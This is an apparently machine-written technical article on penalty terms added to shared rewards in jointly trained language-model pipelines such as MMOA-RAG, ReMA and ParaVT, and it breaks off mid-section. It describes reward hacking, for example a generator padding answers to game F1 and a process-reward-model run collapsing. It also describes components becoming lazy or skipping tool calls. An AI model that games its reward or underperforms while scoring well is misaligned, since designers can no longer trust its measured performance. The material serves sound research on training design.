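# Penalty terms added to a shared reward in language-model pipelines: what they prevent, how they are gamed and how they distort training

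## Pipelines of language models trained on one reward

A language-model pipeline is a system whose components work on a task in sequence, each passing its output to the next. The components are usually large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One may break a question into parts, another may pick out useful documents, and a third may write the answer. Some designers train these components together by reinforcement learning, which samples many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Every component receives the same score, called the shared reward, based on the quality of the final result. That score carries little information about how each component should behave, so designers often add penalty terms, which lower one component's reward when its own output breaks a stated rule.

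A penalty may take a single line of code, but its effect on training is harder to foresee. It can stop the fault it targets and still discourage work that the task needed, and a model can satisfy the rule as written while defeating its purpose.

### A question-answering pipeline

Many of these pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find, because a language model's own knowledge stops at its training date and is not always accurate. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents MMOA-RAG, a RAG pipeline with four parts. A query rewriter turns the user's question into one or more sub-questions. A retriever searches Wikipedia passages for each sub-question and returns ten documents in total, or five each if there are two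 sub-questions. A selector lists the numbers of the documents worth keeping, and a generator writes a short answer from them.

MMOA-RAG keeps its retriever fixed throughout training. The rewriter, selector and generator all run on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a different prompt for each role, so training one role also changes the weights the other two use. The order of steps is also fixed, unlike in the newer search agents that Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) review in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, where a model decides when to search and how to refine its queries.

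A question from HotpotQA, a test set whose questions need facts from more than one document, shows how the parts of a pipeline depend on each other. The question is what the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team's conference was called from 1988 to 1996. The natural way to answer it takes two steps, first finding that the team plays in the America East Conference and then finding that this conference was called the North Atlantic Conference in those years.

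Before joint training, the rewriter produced a single sub-question, about the team's current conference. None of the ten retrieved documents contained the answer. The selector kept eight of them, and the generator answered "Yankee Conference", which appears in the documents about Vermont's former football team. After joint training, the rewriter added a second sub-question, about the conference's name from 1988 to 1996. This question retrieved four irrelevant documents and an article on the America East Conference that gives the old name and its dates. The selector kept only that article, and the generator answered correctly. Chen and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the pipeline succeeds or fails.

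### Token-level F1

The shared reward in MMOA-RAG is token-level F1, a measure of word overlap between the predicted answer and a reference answer. It goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test that treats both answers as unordered bags of tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The evaluator converts both texts to lower case, strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and counts the tokens that the two texts share. Precision P, recall R and the final score follow:

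P = shared tokens / tokens in the prediction

R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With no shared token the score is 0, and where a question has several reference answers the best match counts.

The wrong answer above, "Yankee Conference", has two tokens, and the reference without its article has three: "north", "atlantic" and "conference". They share only "conference", so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and F1 is (1/3) / (5/6) = 0.4. The wrong answer therefore receives two fifths of the full reward for one shared word. The correct answer, "North Atlantic Conference", receives 1. A correct but wordier answer, "North Atlantic Conference from 1988 to 1996", receives only 0.6 because just three of its seven tokens are in the reference.

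Partial credit is useful because correct answers can differ in inessential words. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's and found that they matched exactly 77.0% of the time but reached an F1 of 86.8%, with most of the mismatches due to such words. F1 gives partial credit in these cases, but it is only a proxy for correctness, and the two can differ widely on a single question.

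### Why train the components together

The older way to build such a pipeline is supervised fine-tuning, which trains each component to reproduce example outputs. Each component needs its own examples, and these reflect somebody's guess about what a good sub-question or a good selection looks like. To train their selector, Chen and colleagues labelled a document as useful if it shared any significant word with the question or the reference answer. By that standard almost any page about the University of Vermont is useful, which may be why the selector kept eight documents out of ten before joint training. Careful human labels do not remove the difficulty, because a retriever can do well on human relevance judgments and still return documents that do not help answer the question.

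Joint training replaces these local targets with the score of the final answer. Chen and colleagues kept supervised fine-tuning as a warm start and then trained the three components together. Average F1, on a scale of 100, rose from 44.69 to 48.29 on HotpotQA, from 42.97 to 46.40 on 2WikiMultihopQA (another multi-hop set) and from 46.71 to 48.59 on AmbigQA, whose questions need only one hop.

Joint training helps modestly here, but these gains also include the benefit of further training on the metric used in the test. In a second experiment, which comes closer to separating the two benefits, leaving any one component out of the joint stage gave worse results than training all three. The advantage over rival methods also depends on the retriever. MMOA-RAG beat the best of them by 1.8 to 2.7 points of F1 with the retriever used in training, but by less than 0.7 points with another retriever,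 BGE.

### Reinforcement learning on text

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to text. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the prompt and the tokens so far. Training samples outputs from these probabilities. In a pipeline, one sampled run goes from the question to the scored answer. The reward normally comes at the end of an output, and every earlier token gets zero.

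An update makes the tokens of good outputs more probable and those of bad outputs less so. An F1 of 0.4 is poor on an easy question but respectable on a hard one, so algorithms judge an output by its advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates the policy's expected reward. The sign of the advantage determines whether the output's tokens become more or less probable, and its size determines how strongly the update changes their probability. The main algorithms differ in how they obtain the baseline.

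Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, which uses the text so far to predict the reward still to come. PPO also clips each update so that no single batch moves the policy far. In MMOA-RAG, a token's contribution to the training objective stops growing once its probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) extends the method to several policies with one reward. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested it on StarCraft, simulated football and the card game Hanabi, among others. Their critic can see information about the whole team, which does no harm because the critic is used only in training. A version whose critic sees only one agent's observations, trained on the same shared reward, performed about as well on the StarCraft maps.

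Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without a critic and so saves the memory of a second large model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other. For output i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the output receives that same value. Suppose that four answers to the Vermont question score 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.36, so the advantages are roughly 1.54, −0.14, −0.14 and −1.26, and "Yankee Conference" becomes slightly less likely. Had the other three answers all scored 0, the same wrong answer would have had an advantage of 1.73, and training would have reinforced it strongly. If all four score alike, every advantage is zero and the rewards give no direction to the update.

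A pipeline can break the condition that all outputs in a group answer the same prompt. If the rewriter words its sub-questions differently in two runs, the selector may receive different documents, and its two outputs then cannot be compared directly.

Most of these methods also charge the model for drifting away from its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, followed earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and trained on the modified reward

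R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy in training, ρ the starting model and β a weight. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to keep the outputs varied and coherent, and within the range where their learned reward was still a valid guide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives much the same reason: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit its errors.

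MMOA-RAG has no learned reward model, but it keeps the penalty, with β between 0.06 and 0.2. If training has made an output ten times as probable as it was initially, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, and the deduction is between 0.14 and 0.46. This is sizeable compared with the 0.6 difference between the wrong and right Vermont answers.

GRPO moves the penalty out of the reward and into the training loss so that it does not affect the advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard implementation. Lin and colleagues explain that DAPO, a later variant for models that reason at length, drops the penalty because training of this kind can move a model far from its starting point.

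### The credit problem

A shared reward is one number for a whole run and does not show which component earned or lost it. When the pipeline answered "Yankee Conference", the rewriter, selector and generator each received 0.4. But no document in that run contained the correct answer, so the selector could not have supplied it. Adding a second sub-question would have helped most.

The successful run has the same defect in reverse. All three components and both sub-questions received the full reward, although the selector discarded every document retrieved for the first sub-question. The passage that Chen and colleagues reproduce from the article the selector kept does not mention Vermont. The generator apparently matched the dates without needing the first hop.

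Upstream components can also be rewarded when the generator answers from memory. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama model reached an F1 of 31.18 without documents and 30.67 with them. Some questions will therefore score well no matter how bad the sub-questions were.

Averaging over many runs helps, because a sub-question that contributes nothing will not correlate with higher scores, and the training updates for and against it will roughly cancel. But each run takes computation, and variation in all three components affects the score, which makes the signal for any one of them noisier. Yang and colleagues describe the same difficulty within a single output, where methods such as GRPO give every token equal credit regardless of what it contributed.

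Averaging cannot correct behaviour that leaves the final score unchanged. If the selector lists the same document twice and the generator still answers correctly, F1 does not penalise the repetition. Under a shared reward, a component can even contribute almost nothing while the others do the work.

### Reward hacking, reward shaping and penalty terms

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave an influential early account, with the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the proxy reward used in training unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all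 policies, including those that act at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. F1 is a proxy for correctness, so it cannot have a guarantee this strong. The theorem does not imply that any particular training run will go wrong, because training visits only some policies.

Reward shaping means changing the reward to guide or speed up learning. The name comes from B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons, in which he rewarded successive approximations to the behaviour he wanted. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed which changes leave the best policy unchanged. Besides rescaling the reward, a designer can add the change in some function of the state from one step to the next, which is now called potential-based shaping. Any other addition may make a worse policy optimal unless further assumptions hold, and Ng and colleagues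 traced several well-known failures of shaping to such additions.

An auxiliary term is any bonus or penalty added to the task reward. The practice grew out of shaping, and Yang and colleagues list auxiliary terms for language models that encourage a suitable length, a required format or readable grammar. A penalty term is an auxiliary term that deducts from one component's reward when that component's output breaks a rule. Chen and colleagues use the phrase for the deductions in MMOA-RAG, which they added to stabilise and speed up training. For example, the rewriter loses half a point of reward if it produces more than four sub-questions. Such a penalty stays at zero until the output breaks the rule, whereas the KL penalty grows with the model's drift.

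Both the idea of steering a system with penalties and the worry about it are older than these pipelines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers penalising a robot for how much influence it has over its surroundings, and points out that the robot might then smash a vase to lose the option of breaking it later. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that each shaping term added to a language model's reward gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

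## What components do when only the shared reward counts

A component trained only on the shared reward can exploit a flaw in the score, do unnecessary work that the score does not penalize, or degenerate into producing malformed or empty text. Penalties are meant to prevent all three, though only the first is clearly reward hacking.

### Exploitation, waste and collapse

A generator could exploit token-level F1 by giving more than one answer. Suppose a question has a one-word answer and the generator gives equal probability to "Paris" and "London". If it names one city, it scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. If it writes both, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so it scores 0.67 every time. Training on F1 would favour the double answer, which is gaming because the reward rises while the answer becomes useless to a reader.

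A component can waste searches without changing the score, as when a rewriter uses six sub-questions where two would do. The four extra searches take time and money, but training neither encourages nor discourages them, so this is usually drift rather than gaming. The distinction is less clear when extra searches raise the score slightly. If the designer cares about the cost of searching, a rewriter that triples its searches to gain 0.001 of F1 has raised the measured reward but lowered the true reward, which fits the definition of reward hacking.

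Scoring each step instead of the final answer does not remove the problem. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes a search system whose search, summary and update agents share a reward for each turn, equal to the improvement in answer quality since the previous turn. The search agent earns 0 when it stops. With the shared reward alone, it also earns 0 for another search that leaves answer quality unchanged, so training does not favor stopping over that search.

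In a collapse, a component starts producing empty, repetitive or broken output that the next component cannot read. This is not gaming, because the score normally falls too. A format penalty may still help, because it can distinguish between outputs that all score zero on the task.

In *JADE* (2026), a retrieval pipeline trained on F1, all components share a penalty for reasoning rounds and retrievals, which is meant to limit waste, but each component receives its own penalty for breaking its output format.

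### Free-riding under equal credit

Free-riding means receiving the team's reward while contributing little to it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists it among the main risks of a shared reward. Economists study the problem with public-goods games, in which everyone shares the benefit of a common good but each player pays for their own contribution.

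Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, applied such a game to language models that work one after another. Each agent receives

Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + γcᵢ²/B + ρC/n − P·[C < B]

where ℓᵢ is the agent's own cost, for example in tokens, cᵢ is the score of its contribution, C is the final score, B is the score the team needs and n is the number of agents. The weight γ sets a bonus for the agent's own contribution and ρ sets the size of the shared part. Every agent pays P if the team fails.

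Liang and colleagues prove that, under three conditions on these weights, the game has a unique equilibrium in which every agent contributes and the task succeeds. One condition is that ρ must exceed n times the highest marginal cost of quality. With three agents and a marginal cost of 0.5, ρ must exceed 1.5. If ρ were 1, an agent would get back only 1/3 from the shared part for one more unit of quality, which is less than the marginal cost. The proof assumes that every agent contributes some minimum amount, so it does not cover an agent that does nothing.

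A purely shared reward has no private cost ℓᵢ. A component that can raise the final score receives the whole increase, and it saves nothing by holding back. The standard policy-gradient formula makes the same point. If R is the shared reward, b a baseline that does not depend on component i's output yᵢ, and ∇ᵢ the gradient with respect to that component's weights, then

∇ᵢ E[R] = E[(R − b) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(yᵢ)]

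On average, the shared reward moves each component in the direction that raises the team's score. If a component still ends up idle, the cause is the learning process rather than the incentives. For example, a component can become redundant when a partner already does all the work. Extra work from that component then doesn't change the score, so training has nothing to reinforce.

When components are penalized individually, each again loses reward for its own effort. If either the rewriter or the selector could fix a problem, each gets a higher reward when the other fixes it.

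The noise that other components add to a shared reward can also leave a component idle. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares the shared reward with an estimate of how much the outcome depends on a given agent. For one role, the estimate before training was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward with three agents and 0.09 times as noisy with nine. In nine-agent teams, copies of an agent that learned from the estimate beat copies that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In three-agent teams, all four of the study's training predictions failed. A pipeline with three trained components may therefore be too small for this noise to matter much.

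Zhang argues that when every decision in a run receives the same credit, the signal for any single decision can become harder to detect as the run gets longer. Zhang offers this as a heuristic and does not say how quickly this happens.

Agents given equal credit do not always become idle. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains all its agents on one collective advantage, with no individual credit. It cites earlier work, including StarCraft experiments by Yu and colleagues, in which agents with shared weights, trained on the team reward alone, performed as well as those trained with more elaborate credit methods. In another earlier experiment, such agents learned to divide the work in a game of hide-and-seek.

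### Lazy agents in ReMA

The most detailed evidence of a language-model component that stops contributing comes from mathematics. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system that Wan and colleagues introduced earlier that year. In ReMA, a meta-thinking agent breaks the problem down, sets intermediate goals and adapts the plan, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. They take turns until the meta-thinking agent signals that the work is finished and the reasoning agent states the answer. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts. The only reward is for the final answer, and every turn by either agent receives the same advantage.

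In one of their examples, the task is to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". In ReMA, the meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation itself. It accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and got 7!/2! = 2520 instead of the correct 7!/(2!·2!) = 1260. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The meta-thinking agent then declared the work finished, and the reasoning agent copied out 2520.

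To measure such laziness, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that Bogdan and colleagues had developed for single models. They block the model's attention to one agent's message, so that the model computes its next message as if the blocked one were absent. They define the message's causal influence as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. A value near zero means the message made almost no difference to what came next. Both helpful and misleading messages can have a large influence, so the measure does not distinguish between them.

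Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version whose prompts forbade blank or trivial replies and told the meta-thinking agent to leave the final calculation to its partner. This narrowed the gap in influence but did not close it. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including those for Dr. MAMR, their own method. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems, and the average covers seven mathematics benchmarks.

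| System | MATH500 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair of agents | 75.0 | 50.24 |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 51.97 |
| ReMA with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 | – |
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 75.5 | 55.08 |
| Pair trained with Dr. MAMR | 78.4 | 58.43 |

The MATH500 differences between the first three systems are small. The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems, and across all seven benchmarks ReMA training helped a little. The comparison with a single agent is more informative, because two agents trained with ReMA did worse on average than one agent trained with GRPO, so the second role brought no benefit. That gap is consistent with the fall in influence, but it does not prove that laziness was the cause.

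### A charge on turns inside the loss

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the laziness to a detail of the training loss. ReMA divides each run's contribution to the loss by its number of turns, T, so that long runs do not dominate the update. If Z is the gradient that one turn would contribute without this division, the turn actually contributes g = Z/T. Now take two runs that share the same beginning and earn the same final reward, a short one with T_S turns and a long one with T_L. For the same turn in both runs,

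‖g_S‖ / ‖g_L‖ = (T_L / T_S) × (‖Z_S‖ / ‖Z_L‖)

The short run therefore gets the stronger update unless Z_L is at least T_L/T_S times as large as Z_S. If the short run takes two turns, the long run takes four and Z is equal, the short run's update is twice as strong. When both runs reach the right answer, training then reinforces the short one twice as much per turn, as if the reward included a penalty for each turn.

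Zhang and colleagues add that the preference for short runs also holds when both runs fail, because the shorter one is "penalized less". Their formula implies the opposite, since the shorter run has a larger gradient, which discourages it more when the advantage is negative. They describe the same asymmetry in earlier work on answer length, where a similar division favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Dividing by the number of turns therefore favours short runs among successes and long runs among failures. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the two effects roughly cancel, because the advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero.

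The theorem alone therefore does not show that training will favour fewer turns overall, so the case also rests on measurements. In the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than other runs. When Zhang and colleagues put the division back into Dr. MAMR and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 52.34 to 47.85 on OlympiadBench and from 62.5 to 55.0 on AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems. They report that removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it.

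Part of the laziness thus appears to have come from a penalty on turns that was implicit in the loss rather than written into the reward. Adding an explicit penalty for long runs to such a loss would penalize successful runs twice for the same turns. It is sensible to check how the loss averages over turns and tokens before adding any length penalty.

Dr. MAMR removes the division and adds two signals to the advantage of each step, both with weight 0.1. The first is causal influence, which the method averages over messages from different runs that express nearly the same idea, to make the estimate more stable. As printed, the formula gives helpful messages negative values, so the implementation presumably reverses the sign. The second signal applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier replies and begins again. The agent receives +1 if ignoring those replies makes a correct final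 answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and -1 in the opposite cases.

Under Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew during training. ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's remained stable. Reducing laziness does not explain all of the accuracy gain, because Dr. MAMR also had a supervised warm start on examples of restarting. Without the restart signal, it still scored 50.58 on OlympiadBench, compared with 42.58 for ReMA.

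Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every turn with a process reward model, which judges intermediate steps. Training collapsed within about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. However, their printed formula adds the score to the probability ratio in the loss instead of to the advantage, which could destabilise training by itself. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against scoring individual turns.

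### Evidence from retrieval pipelines

There is little direct evidence of free-riding in jointly trained retrieval pipelines. The closest case is *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), which trains a searcher and a generator together. It argues that if both receive the score of the final answer, one is penalised when the other fails. It therefore lets the generator abstain when the evidence is insufficient and uses that decision in the searcher's reward. This addresses misplaced penalties but does not show that either component had stopped contributing.

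The MMOA-RAG results are weak evidence against the idea that one of the components had learned to do nothing, since joint training worked best with all three. But that comparison measures the benefit of training a component, not how much the component contributes afterwards. A more direct test would bypass the selector at several points in training, pass every retrieved document to the generator, and measure how much F1 changes.

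Laziness is also easier in ReMA than in a retrieval pipeline because ReMA's meta-thinking agent can do the reasoning agent's job, as it did in the "ELLIPSE" example. In a retrieval pipeline, the generator cannot search Wikipedia but can sometimes answer from memory, so free-riding is most plausible on questions it can answer without documents.

### Skipped tools in ParaVT

A model can also stop using its sub-agents. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles video and text, to answer questions about long videos. The main agent sees frames from across the video and can request closer looks at several time windows at once. For each window, a sub-agent with the same weights writes a short summary, and the main agent then answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model only on the main agent's text, rewarding correct answers and valid formatting.

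After supervised training, the model averaged 2.5 tool calls per run. Under ordinary GRPO, that number fell to zero by step 7, while task accuracy fluctuated between 0.45 and 0.74. Yang and colleagues explain that the overview frames were enough to answer many questions. Runs with and without tool calls could therefore earn the same reward, so the reward did not consistently favor keeping the calls. Equal rewards alone do not push calls to zero, but many calls were also malformed and could not run, which may have made calling a tool the riskier choice.

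Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the designer wants the tools for. If the designer only wants correct answers, skipping an unnecessary search is efficient. Averaged over the six test results that Yang and colleagues report for each version, accuracy was 59.7 before ordinary GRPO and 59.9 after it, so losing tool calls during training did no visible harm. But if the designer wants the model to learn when a closer look is needed, the same behaviour is a failure, because a model that never calls a tool cannot learn when a call would help. Zhang describes how Moonshot used temporary bonuses in training Kimi K2.5 to try to prevent a related fault, in which an orchestrator never learns to start its sub-agents.

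Yang and colleagues first tried a penalty for skipping tools. It preserved the calls, but the format stayed poor. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of sampled outputs with a properly closed reasoning section had fallen from 51.8% to 26.8% by step 9, and the share with a readable tool call from 47.4% to 18.2%. The step 9 figures come from only 56 outputs. The model often left out the final answer or switched to another tool-call notation, apparently one learned before this training.

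Their eventual method treats the two faults separately. A format term rewards closing the reasoning section and penalizes leaving it open. To address the missing tool calls, the training data vary the number of overview frames between 4 and 64, so that some questions are hard to answer without a closer look. On those questions, using the tool tends to earn more task reward than skipping it. A flat penalty would lower the reward for every skipped call, including unnecessary ones. The full method also keeps a small reward for well-formed calls. Without it, the average number of calls fell from 0.21 to 0.04.

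| Training method | Format reward | Tool calls per run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.13 | 0.02 | 59.9 |
| Varied frames without the new format measures | 0.10 | 1.36 | 59.4 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.21 | 60.9 |

Varying the frames without the new format measures produced the most tool calls and the lowest accuracy of the three, so the number of calls is a poor measure of the tool's usefulness. The counts also come from random sampling during training. At test time, when the model always chose its most probable next token, the full method called a tool on at least 99.6% of questions in every test set for which Yang and colleagues report tool use.

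Good formatting does not guarantee tool use either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model with a weaker tendency to call tools, kept its formatting nearly perfect under the same training but made no tool calls in 520 steps. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that the weaker tendency was the cause.

### Format collapse in a knowledge-graph tool

In ParaVT, the format deteriorated but some outputs remained usable. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) reports a complete collapse. Sun and Kazakov trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using Freebase, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The model could list an entity's relations or follow one in either direction to other entities. Entities appeared as opaque codes, and a failed query returned an empty list with no explanation.

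All the main experiments began with supervised training on 5,000 worked examples. In the first, the reward scored only the final answer, half by exact match and half by F1. By the end, none of the 3,531 test outputs had a valid format and no answer matched exactly. A second run rewarded only exact matches and used settings from Search-R1, an earlier system that learned to use web search. Again, no output had a valid format. However, 36.45% contained the correct answer somewhere, so the model had kept some ability to answer but lost the required format.

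Sun and Kazakov attribute the collapse to a lack of useful signal early in training. Before reinforcement learning, the model matched the reference answer on only about 0.1% of test questions. Under the exact-match reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight outputs fail, whether or not their format is valid. The format can therefore deteriorate without lowering the reward, and once it is lost, even correct answers earn nothing. The policy gained no reward by breaking the format, so this is a failure to learn.

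Rewarding only the answer does not always destroy the format. Search-R1 used such a reward successfully with web search, where even a poor query returns readable text. Sun and Kazakov suggest that empty error messages and the model's unfamiliarity with Freebase both contributed to the loss of format in their experiment, which cannot separate the two. Adding rewards for valid tool calls and for following the right relations raised exact matches to 32.5%, but only one of the 3,531 answers was both correct and based on a tool's output.

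## How penalties are written into the reward: MMOA-RAG and its successors

MMOA-RAG, the pipeline in the Vermont example, has one penalty for each of its three trained components. It penalizes too many sub-questions, a badly written list of documents, and a long-winded answer, all faults that the F1 score of the final answer may not reflect. Two later systems by some of the same researchers, MAO-ARAG and JADE, also deduct reward for the cost of running the pipeline.

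### The three rules in MMOA-RAG

During joint training, component i receives

Rᵢ = R_shared + Pᵢ

where R_shared is the F1 of the final answer, between 0 and 1, and Pᵢ is the component's own penalty. Pᵢ is zero unless the component breaks its rule.

| Component | Rule | Pᵢ if the output breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | At most four sub-questions | −0.5 |
| Selector | No repeated document numbers, and a list in the required format | −1 |
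| Generator | An answer within a length limit | −0.5 |

A short program can check each rule from the component's own output, without human labels or a second model. It can check the rewriter and the selector before the generator answers. The deductions are flat, so the rewriter's penalty is no larger for ten sub-questions than for five, and no larger for four than for one.

A valid selection looks like "Document0,Document3,Document9". The selector can produce only the word "Document", the document numbers and commas, which rules out most malformed lists. The penalty covers the remaining errors, which are repeated numbers and misplaced words or commas.

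Chen and colleagues describe the generator's limit only as "a certain length", with no figure in the main text or the appendices. The figure matters because a limit of ten tokens would penalise many full-sentence answers, while a limit of 200 would penalise only runaway text.

The prompts already contain some of the requirements that the penalties enforce. The selector's prompt shows the required format, and the generator's prompt specifies an answer that is as brief and accurate as possible. The rewriter's prompt includes an instruction to avoid duplicate sub-questions but does not mention the limit of four, so the model can learn that limit only by exceeding it in training and losing reward.

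The selector's penalty is the most severe. Since F1 never exceeds 1, a selector that breaks its rule receives at most 0, the same reward as a valid selection when the final answer is completely wrong. The rewriter's penalty is less severe, because a fifth sub-question still increases the reward if it raises F1 by more than 0.5.

### One run with one broken rule

Suppose that on the Vermont question the rewriter writes two sub-questions, the selector lists the America East article twice, and the generator answers "North Atlantic Conference". The answer is correct, so R_shared is 1. The rewriter and the generator each receive 1, and the selector receives 1 − 1 = 0. With the shared reward alone, the selector would also have received 1.

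The KL penalty then lowers or raises each of these rewards. It applies at the last token of a component's output, together with Rᵢ, and compares the model in training with the model after supervised fine-tuning. The results below are for the same run, with a penalty weight β of 0.1 and some invented probabilities.

| Component | F1 | Rule penalty | Probability of the output compared with the supervised model | KL term | Final reward |
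|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 1 | 0 | 3 times as high | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Selector | 1 | −1 | 10 times as high | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Generator | 1 | 0 | half as high | +0.07 | 1.07 |

The generator's reward rises slightly because its output has become less probable than it was at the start. The KL term lowers the reward on average over many outputs, but it can raise or lower the reward for a single output.

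The KL term can be as large as the rule penalties. At β = 0.2, the highest value in MMOA-RAG, an output that has become 12 times as probable loses 0.5, as much as the rewriter loses for a fifth sub-question. At the lowest value, 0.06, an output must become about 4,200 times as probable to lose as much. The comparison covers the whole output, so an average increase of 15% per token is enough over 60 tokens.

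### From the penalty to the update

MMOA-RAG computes a separate advantage for each token by summing the errors in the critic's predictions at that token and all later ones. An error's weight shrinks by 5% for each token of distance. If the critic does not predict a penalty, the error occurs at the end of the output, and only about 5% of it reaches a token 60 places earlier.

If a rewriter has just written five sub-questions, a penalty that the critic didn't predict therefore mainly discourages the last few words of the fifth. As the critic learns the rule, its prediction starts to drop where the fifth sub-question begins. The error then arises at that point, so training discourages the rewriter from starting a fifth sub-question. The penalty can become quite precise, but only after the critic has trained on enough violations.

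For each question, the training program stores one record for each of the three roles, containing that component's input, output and reward. When the selector repeats a document, the deduction appears only in the selector's record. All three records update the shared Llama model, because MMOA-RAG sums their contributions in one training objective. Only the different prompts and inputs tie the effect of the deduction to the selector's role.

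Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sharing weights can make training unstable as the number of agents grows, but argue that three agents are few enough. They note that MMOA-RAG did better than two systems that each trained a single component by reinforcement learning. Those systems also differ in what they train, so the comparison shows only that sharing weights did not prevent good results.

### Ten documents for any number of sub-questions

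The selector always receives ten documents, however many sub-questions there are. If the retriever divides the places evenly, five sub-questions bring in two documents each. Adding sub-questions therefore replaces the lower-ranked results of one search with the top results of another.

This division discourages excessive sub-questions even without a penalty. If the necessary document ranks third for its sub-question, the selector sees it when there are two sub-questions but not when there are five. Missing it lowers F1 and therefore the rewriter's reward. Extra sub-questions would not have hidden the necessary document for the Vermont question, because the America East article was listed first for the second sub-question. F1 does not measure the time and money that each search takes, but the limit of four caps that waste.

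The generator's penalty also overlaps with F1. If the reference answer has three tokens and the generator's answer contains all of them among n tokens in total, then

F1 = 6 / (n + 3)

Even without a penalty, a 20-token answer scores 0.26 and a 50-token answer 0.11, so long answers lose most of their reward. The penalty makes more difference when the answer is wrong, because a short wrong answer and a long one can both score zero, and then only the penalty favours the short one.

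### The stated purpose and the evidence

Chen and colleagues use the penalties to make training faster and more stable. They give much the same reason for the supervised warm start, which reduces the range of outputs the model has to explore, and for restricting the selector's vocabulary. The KL penalty and PPO's clipping also limit how far and how fast the model changes, so even a stable training run would not show how much the penalties had contributed.

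The main results concern joint training as a whole. Chen and colleagues trained the full pipeline and two shorter ones, one without a rewriter and one without a selector. The table gives F1 after supervised training and after joint training.

| Pipeline | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter, selector and generator | 44.69 → 48.29 | 42.97 → 46.40 | 46.71 → 48.59 |
| Selector and generator | 43.14 → 47.07 | 42.40 → 45.25 | 45.82 → 47.19 |
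| Rewriter and generator | 45.00 → 47.94 | 42.91 → 46.19 | 45.31 → 47.53 |

For the full pipeline, exact matches rose by 2.2 to 3.1 points, so the gain did not come only from partial credit. Some of the gain also carried over to new questions. After training only on HotpotQA, MMOA-RAG scored 45.62 on AmbigQA, compared with 44.08 for the best competing method trained the same way.

Joint training improved the pipeline without a rewriter by 3.93 points on HotpotQA, slightly more than the 3.60 points for the full pipeline. Removing the rewriter also removed the penalty that limits its sub-questions, so joint training can evidently help without that penalty. But the comparison cannot show whether the penalty helps a pipeline that has a rewriter.

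The main ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues kept all three components in the pipeline but left one out of joint training.

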